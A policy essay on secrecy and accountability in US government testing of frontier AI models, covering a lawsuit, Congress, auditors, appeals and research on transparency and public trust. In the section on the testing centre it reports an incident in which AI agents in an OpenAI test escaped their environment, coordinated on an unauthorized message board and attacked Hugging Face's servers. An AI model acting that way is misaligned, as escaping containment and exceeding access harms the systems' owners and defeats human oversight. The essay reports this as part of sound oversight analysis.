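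A fair compromise would keep most names secret for now but publish how many organizations applied, how many got access, which industries they came from, whether any were foreign governments, and what criteria officials used. An auditor could read the full list and check it for political donations, personal ties and unexplained refusals. The government could name any partner that consents, and reconsider naming the others once the model is on sale to everyone. By then a thief would gain less from knowing who had it first, though the developer might still want to protect its customer list.

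The messages probably contain more than names. A letter giving an organization early access would normally set out what the organization may do with the model, whether it must report the flaws it finds, and when its access ends. ONCD told the group that it could not reasonably separate any releasable material from the exempt material in any of the 28 records. A judge can test that claim by reading two or three of the messages in private.

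### The testing centre

The government already had an office that tested AI models and published some of the results. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. That September, CAISI reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Developers, customers and critics could read the report and dispute its methods.

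In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and cited by Gizmodo. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public would see.

CAISI had little protection in that fight. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, its first full year, whereas Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. The department had created CAISI, and no statute guaranteed its independence or required it to publish, so officials could stop the reports with an instruction. Because they tied the pause to carrying out an order, not to a date, nobody outside can say when it should end.

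Still, a testing office can gain a lot from being close to the White House. Its staff can take an alarming result straight to someone with the power to act on it. BIS restricted two models within hours. An independent board might have published an excellent report, but only after millions of people had started using them. Agencies may also respond faster to the White House than to a small technical office. An office with $10 million and no legal powers may get most of its influence from a senior official who wants its results.

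The drawback is that the same official can decide which results anyone else sees. An administration that has promised American leadership in AI may not want to announce that an American model failed a test. It could also publicize one developer's failures and hide another's. Protect Democracy alleges that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how their technology could be used. The group is suing the government, so its account is not neutral, but a testing office should not depend on the goodwill of officials accused of such retaliation.

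CAISI could keep most of its influence if its private advice and its public reports followed separate rules. Its testers could brief the White House on the day they find a serious problem. A statute could then require them to publish a summary within, say, 60 days, and let officials remove dangerous details but not the test result. Officials would still hear first, which is why they find the office useful, but they could not keep a failure secret indefinitely.

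The OpenAI incident of July 2026 makes the pause harder to defend. AI models in an internal test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, which host AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on what went wrong. The same day two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

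Protect Democracy contrasts these reports with the government's silence. Independent testers who want to prevent another escape cannot find out whether the federal review covers this kind of behaviour, so they may duplicate its work or miss the same things. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI chose to invite the outside groups. But the reports show that people can publish a detailed account of a dangerous failure within about six weeks, while the company is still fixing the causes.

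### What Congress can do

In August, a group of senators wrote to the administration to ask what process and standards officials use when they restrict a model's development, release, export or customers. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", which was sensible because it would have kept the main answer public. Representative Lori Trahan called it disappointing that the White House had chosen to block the testing framework's release. Neither the letter nor her criticism could compel an answer, and on 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

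Congress had more leverage over GOLD EAGLE. Companies share information about software flaws through it partly because the 2015 cybersecurity law protects them from some lawsuits. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, after a six-week lapse the previous autumn and two short extensions. A senior official admitted that without the protections, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend them until 11 December, but the House had not yet agreed when Protect Democracy sued.

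An expiring law should give Congress a good opportunity to demand answers, but members risked voting without the facts, as they had with the phone-records programme in 2011. The White House had not published GOLD EAGLE's terms or its list of participants. Congress could make any longer renewal conditional on disclosing both. If there is a good reason to hide the participants' names, they could go only to cleared members. This would be a small concession for the administration if the terms are as harmless as it suggests.

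State legislators had even less information. Protect Democracy told the court that one state legislature faced votes on AI standards at the end of its session without having seen the federal framework. A state that hasn't seen the framework may duplicate a federal test, contradict it, or leave a gap because it assumes the federal government has dealt with the problem.

Some members of Congress would replace the voluntary system with one required by law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government more power over developers than the government openly claims under the 2026 framework, but it would set out that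 power in a public law that voters could read and courts could interpret.

### The companies' own auditors

The administration's latest measures concern oversight inside the companies. On 29 September the president and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

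The auditors may therefore start work a month before anyone has settled the standards. They could use the time to learn how each company operates, but a company might also shape its auditor's expectations before the government sets its own. Financial auditors face a similar risk of company influence because the companies they audit choose and pay them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms and barred them from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. The administration could apply both measures to AI auditors and require them to send serious findings to CAISI as well as to the company.

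Auditors can find out whether a developer followed its own safety procedures, but even excellent ones have no authority to check whether officials treated developers equally, chose trusted partners fairly or graded a test properly. The Commerce and Treasury departments have inspectors general who could examine their parts of the work. ONCD, which was responsible for the framework, is the hardest office to inspect because it belongs to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general.

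### How a company could appeal

A developer's right to appeal depends on how the government restricts its model. If BIS issues an export-control directive, the company can appeal to the head of the bureau, but the directive normally stays in force during the appeal. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that usually lets courts overturn an agency's unreasonable actions. The company could still argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that takes months and Anthropic had 90 minutes.

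The directive also cut customers off from models they were paying for. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech sued the United States in a complaint that described the directive. BIS lifted the controls a week later. Courts are often unwilling to decide a dispute once the government has ended the restriction, so a challenge to a short suspension may never get a full hearing.

An informal request is even harder to challenge. When OpenAI limited its models to approved customers, it was accepting a request, so a judge had no order to review. A company may prefer accepting a request to fighting in public, especially if it needs the government's approval for its next model. An organization that wanted to be a trusted partner and heard nothing would also find it hard to bring a challenge, since it may not know that anyone considered its name.

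The government could fix much of this without slowing an emergency decision. It could act at once and send the company written reasons within three days. An official who had no part in the original decision could then review it within two weeks, with technical advice from someone outside the agency. Requests should go through the same process, so that officials cannot avoid a review by requesting a restriction instead of ordering it. The government could later publish how many restrictions it imposed or requested, and how many it withdrew after an appeal.

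### Scorecard for early December 2026

| Question | The position now | A change that would not help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can see the rules?** | The officials who use them and the companies they invited. The public has leaks, a title and a page count. | Publish the framework without the thresholds and the storage arrangements, and name the law behind each power. |
| **Who can check their use?** | No independent body has the announced job of checking the whole process. Inspectors general can examine some departments but not ONCD, and the new auditors will check companies. | Give a cleared committee and the Government Accountability Office the test results, the decisions and the full list of partners. |
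| **What does the public learn?** | Whatever developers, leakers and litigants reveal. Officials told CAISI in June to pause its reports, with no published end date. | Report each year how many models officials reviewed, how long they took, what they restricted and how many partners they approved in each industry. |
| **How can a company appeal?** | Against an export-control directive, mainly to the bureau that issued it. Against an informal request or a refusal of early access, no published route exists. | Give written reasons within three days and a review by a different official within two weeks. |

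## Finding out whether the public accepts the agency

An agency could adopt every change in that scorecard and still not know whether people accept its decisions. It would need to measure acceptance in several ways, because perceived legitimacy covers attitudes that do not always go together. Someone may trust AI testers in general but think they treated one company unfairly, and a company may obey a ruling it considers illegitimate.

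| What to measure | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **General trust** | Ask whether the agency is competent, honest and acts in the public's interest | People may be rating the government or the president instead |
| **Belief that procedures are fair** | "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?" | People who dislike a decision tend to rate the procedure as less fair |
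| **Willingness to accept an unwelcome decision** | "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" | People may answer differently when a real decision costs them something |
| **Cooperation** | Record how quickly companies supply models and how many insiders report problems | Companies may cooperate out of fear, or because the agency is lenient |

The two quoted questions come from *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016), in which people answered on a seven-point scale. The acceptance question is the most useful for a safety agency, as long as the agency asks people who wanted a different decision. Cooperation is the hardest measure to interpret. For example, when OpenAI agreed to limit its new models in June 2026, it may have done so because it feared an order like the one given to Anthropic, rather than because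 it thought the review was legitimate.

### Trust in an agency few people can see

In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2019), Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues asked 1,546 people what they thought of three Dutch regulators before running an experiment on trust in those agencies. Most respondents (62.8 per cent) trusted the financial markets regulator to do its job well, but only 27.8 per cent had a reasonably good idea of what it did. At least 35 per cent therefore trusted the regulator without having a reasonably good idea of its work.

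When journalists can examine an agency's work, years without a scandal suggest that it is doing well, and people can sensibly trust it more. But if nobody outside can see the work, a bad agency may also go years without a scandal, so the lack of one gives people little reason to trust it more.

Secrecy can even improve people's opinion of an agency's work. *The Secrecy Heuristic* describes experiments in which Americans gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They also rated papers attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council as better when the papers were described as secret. An agency that opens its files may therefore lose some trust that came from secrecy rather than from the quality of its work.

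Trust in secret agencies also depends on who is president. In University of Texas surveys published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, more Democrats regarded the US intelligence agencies as vital in 2021 than in 2020, after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump, while Republican support fell significantly. The agencies probably changed much less than people's opinions of them. The Council also reported that in 2020 only 27 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans thought Congress was responsible for overseeing the agencies. Oversight by cleared congressional committees cannot be the reason people trust the agencies if they do not know the committees exist.

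The Federation of American Scientists' *Transparency for What* (2019) argues that trust is more likely to come from competence and integrity than from openness alone, and that openness might just as easily increase opposition. If so, an agency should not treat every fall in trust as a failure of openness, since readers ought to trust it less when a report reveals bad work.

### Publishing reasons or opening the meeting

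An agency can explain a decision afterwards or let people watch it being made. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues compared the two in *Does transparency generate legitimacy* (2011), published in final form as *When does transparency generate legitimacy* (2014). Their participants read short scenarios about decisions in a school. In one, the school adopted new rules of conduct, and some participants read the reasons for the rules while others read about the discussions that led to them.

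Participants were more willing to accept how the school had made its decision if they learned the reasons for it. Careful reasons given after a closed meeting could have this effect. Opening the meeting worked better only when the people in it argued respectfully and rationally, and an agency cannot guarantee that they will. Like the Federal Reserve study, this result favours publishing reasons promptly over opening the meeting.

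Whether people accept a decision also depends on its subject. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes an experiment in which Jenny de Fine Licht gave 1,032 people an account of a local decision. In some versions, politicians closed a library to fund a non-profit organization. In others, they built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers, which could affect people's safety. Participants read that the decision was not explained, was explained afterwards, or was made in the open. They then rated how fair it was and said whether they would accept it or protest.

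People who read about an open process for the library accepted the result even if they disagreed with it. With the traffic barriers, an open process made people more willing to protest than an explanation afterwards did. De Fine Licht attributes this to a taboo on weighing lives against money, which an open process shows officials doing. In her dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box*, she also concludes from five experiments that openness can reduce perceived legitimacy when lives are at stake.

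That is awkward for a safety agency, which makes such trade-offs routinely. A nuclear regulator that lets a plant postpone an expensive repair is accepting a small extra risk to save money. Danger may not explain the difference between the two cases, though, since people may simply care more about roads than libraries. Even if the effect is real, it is a poor reason to hide the trade-off. If people would object to how an agency values their safety, they have a strong claim to know about it. The agency can explain what the repair would cost, how much risk it would remove and what else the money could pay for.

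### What happened with real regulators

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues asked people what they thought of the three Dutch regulators of financial markets, schools and health care, then randomly assigned each person to read about one of them. A control group read only a general description. Everyone else also read that the regulator had caught an organization breaking the rules, given it a second chance and, a year later, punished it. Some of these people read no explanation of the decision to punish, and others read how the regulator had reached it, why, or both. Then everyone rated the regulator on nine statements about trust.

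Reading about the decision increased trust by roughly a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the middle of the control group to about its 64th percentile. The estimate of the increase is calculated from the published test statistic and assumes groups of equal size. Differences between the five groups explained about 2 per cent of the variation in trust.

The increase was clear for the schools and health care regulators but not for the financial one. The estimates for the financial regulator were also positive, but with only about 100 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an increase of 0.2 standard deviations, so it does not show that openness fails in finance. Giving the reasons did better than the other forms of openness only for the schools regulator, whose decision participants had found hardest.

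Another possible explanation is that people trusted the regulator more for being tough than for being open. Those who read about a decision also learned that the regulator had punished an offender, and most people like that. Agreement rose when the regulator moved from giving a second chance to punishing. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would also need a report in which the regulator behaved badly.

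### The Netherlands and South Korea

*The effect of transparency on trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which openness lowered trust in South Korea. The participants were 381 Dutch and 279 Korean students. Some saw web pages, while control groups saw none, and the students then rated how competent, well-meaning and honest the government was. The table gives average ratings of competence out of five.

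| What the page showed | Dutch students, without and with the page | Korean students, without and with the page |
|---|---|---|
| **A complete account of how officials decided** | 3.38 and 3.28 | 2.66 and 1.73 |
| **Good and bad sides of a policy** | 3.22 and 3.02 | 2.37 and 1.97 |
| **Good results** | 3.15 and 3.23 | 2.93 and 3.23 |
| **Bad results** | 3.15 and 3.07 | 2.93 and 1.87 |

Only the three falls in Korea were statistically significant. The pages did not clearly change how honest or well-meaning the students in either country thought the government was. This is surprising, since one might expect a government that reveals its failures to seem more honest.

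The study suggests a cultural explanation, that Koreans accept larger differences in power, depend more on their government, and are therefore more disturbed to learn that it makes mistakes. Two countries are too few to test this, because they differ in many other ways. The Dutch, for example, have had a free press for much longer, so bad news about government may surprise them less. The Dutch pages were about a city's air pollution and the Korean ones about national policy on identity theft, so the Korean students may have been reacting to a worse policy. Each Korean comparison involved only about 30 to 55 people, and small experiments that find a significant effect often exaggerate it. The results are a good reason to test a report in the country where the agency will use it, but they are weak evidence of how Koreans would react to a nuclear regulator.

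### Getting the decision one wanted

People care about how officials reach a decision, but less than they care about the decision itself. Esaiasson and colleagues measured both in 27 Swedish experiments. In 18 of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. They varied how each class decided, for example by a vote or by leaving it to an expert.

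Whether people got the outcome they wanted affected their acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. In one experiment with 312 adults, when the decision was about a ban, the outcome mattered about four times as much as holding a referendum instead of letting expert administrators decide. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made a difference. People who didn't get the outcome they wanted also rated the same procedure as less fair, so an agency that becomes stricter may get lower fairness ratings even if it is as fair as before.

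Pfeuffer found something similar in an online experiment with 929 participants, where a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people trusted and accepted an AI system that allocated resources. An agency that wants to know whether people respect its authority therefore has to study those who disagree with it.

### Secrecy in security policy

Some newer experiments test reactions to secrecy itself, though mostly in foreign policy. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, participants generally disliked secret talks, but minded less if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely. They were less forgiving when a government used secrecy to avoid criticism at home. This gives an agency another reason to print the specific justification beside each redaction.

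People seem to judge officials more harshly for breaking the rules on secrecy than for keeping secrets. The experiments in *Documents and democracy* (2025) found that the public generally tolerates secrecy, but that the White House's mishandling of classified documents reduced confidence in democratic institutions as a whole. In a master's thesis, Mackeviciute compared a city council's voluntary release of information with disclosure by others. Voluntary release did not improve people's view of the decision, but a leak made them more likely to think the procedure was unfair and the council untrustworthy. An agency that publishes its own failure may therefore gain no approval, but still lose less trust than if a newspaper revealed it.

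Having openness laws may not by itself increase public trust. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested whether reading about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act would make Americans trust agencies more. In two experiments, trust was about the same or slightly lower among those who read about them. Clearer writing also has limits. In an experiment described in Bocconi University's *When Policy Transparency Pays*, better presentation always helped people understand a policy, but made them more willing to pay a tax for it in only one policy area.

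Officials can also use partial disclosure to win support. According to *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), comments from unnamed officials can increase support for military force by leading people to infer it is succeeding. None of these studies tested secrecy at an agency that oversees AI, but an unnamed official who tells reporters that a secret test went well could have the same effect. Overseers should compare such statements with the record.

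### The 2009 bank stress tests

Bank supervisors normally keep their examination results secret, partly because customers who learn that a bank is weak may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. But during the financial crisis in 2009, American supervisors examined the 19 largest bank holding companies together, starting in late February, and published the results on 7 May. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke 2009) called this joint examination unprecedented. The supervisors estimated how each company would cope if the economy did even worse than expected.

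Headlines collected by beSpacific reported that the 19 companies' losses could reach $599 billion. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) found that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital to absorb losses and keep lending. By November those ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve (2009), which believed that publishing the results had helped increase public confidence.

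The Federal Reserve was judging its own programme, but share prices offer some separate evidence. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied them in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010). Before the announcement, investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected then lost more of their value. Investors had therefore learned something new from the results, and publishing bad news about named banks did not cause the panic that secrecy was meant to prevent.

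Besides publication, the programme offered government money to any bank that could not raise enough privately, as GAO explains. Investors may have calmed down mainly because of that offer, or because the economy and the stock market were already starting to recover. Share prices also reflect what investors think a bank is worth, rather than whether they think its supervisor is legitimate. And investors read such reports closely because they lose money if they misjudge them, whereas most people have no such reason to study a report on an AI model.

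A safety agency can still copy the way supervisors announced each shortfall together with a deadline and a means of fixing it. This will work for a power station that needs more guards, but not for an AI model that gives weapons advice if nobody knows how to fix it. The agency would then have no remedy to announce, whereas the supervisors could point to the government's money.

### Whom Americans trust to oversee AI

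Surveys suggest that Americans want AI to be overseen but disagree about who should oversee it. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten think it urgent for the government to pursue regulation. He also cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less than Republicans did, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans controlled it.

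Rose gives neither the exact question nor the percentages for each party, and the wording could greatly affect the answers. "Independent experts" sounds attractive partly because it leaves out who chooses them, who pays them and what they can do if a company ignores them. A real testing agency would probably be part of the government and employ experts, so the comparison cannot show whether people would trust it. The party gap may also reverse with the next president, as it did for the intelligence agencies.

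A more useful survey would describe an actual arrangement and vary one detail between two randomly assigned groups. Everyone could read, "A government office staffed by scientists tests powerful AI models before companies release them." Half would then learn that the president can dismiss the office's head at any time, and half that the president needs a reason a court can review. Each person would rate how much they trust the office to report a dangerous result that embarrasses the president. Repeating the survey under a president from the other party would show whether people value independence itself or only want to restrain an opponent.

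Rose is more optimistic about involving the public directly. He cites Taiwan, where the former digital minister Audrey Tang credits new ways of consulting people online with helping to raise trust in government from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. That rise is much larger than any in the experiments, but there was no comparison group. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic unusually well, so consultation may explain only part of the rise.

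### A test the agency could run

An agency can find out how people react to its own reports by showing two versions to random groups. Suppose it is deciding whether to publish reports as full as the one on Heron 3, the invented model. It could hire an independent research organization to do the following:

1. Recruit a random sample of adults and ask whether they would rather see a powerful new AI model released now or held back for more tests.
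2. Tell them that the case is invented, and give each person a decision that goes against their preference.
3. Randomly give half of them a short report with only the decision and one sentence of explanation. Give the others the same decision with the test results, the reasons, the dissent and a list of what the agency withheld.
4. Ask everyone how willing they are to accept the decision, how fair the process was and how much they trust the agency, along with a few factual questions to check that they understood the report.

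The agency should choose the main measure beforehand, preferably willingness to accept the decision. Otherwise it could ask ten questions and announce whichever answer looked best. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 0.2, n is about 390, or 780 people altogether. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, this means detecting a change of 0.3 points. Detecting half that change would take four times as many people.

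Finding out whether the fuller report affects Democrats and Republicans differently takes more people. If the sample is split evenly between them, detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects takes about 785 people in each of the four groups, or just over 3,100 in all. If an agency surveys only 780 people and finds no significant difference between the parties, it should not conclude from this that they reacted alike.

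A third group of 390 people would make the test much more informative. They would get an equally full report on an agency that cut its tests short at the developer's request and whose managers overruled the testers without giving reasons. If people trust this agency as much as the careful one, the fuller report is impressing them with its length and tables without helping them judge the agency's work. If they trust the careless agency less, the report is helping them judge, even if average trust does not rise.

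The research organization should publish its plan beforehand and the results afterwards, whatever they are. Without that rule, an agency could keep testing ways to describe a failure until it found the most soothing one. If the fuller report doesn't affect acceptance, the agency still has reason to publish it, because legislators, journalists and rival experts can use the details even if most people ignore them.

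People who read an invented report for five minutes may react differently when they read in the news that a model they use every day has failed a test, so the agency should repeat the survey after its first real controversy. It also needs to ask companies and potential informants separately. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, but an outside interviewer could ask their staff, in confidence, whether they would report a hidden danger to the agency and what they think would happen to them if they did. The agency can also count the reports it receives, though a rise could mean that insiders trust it more or that they are seeing more danger.
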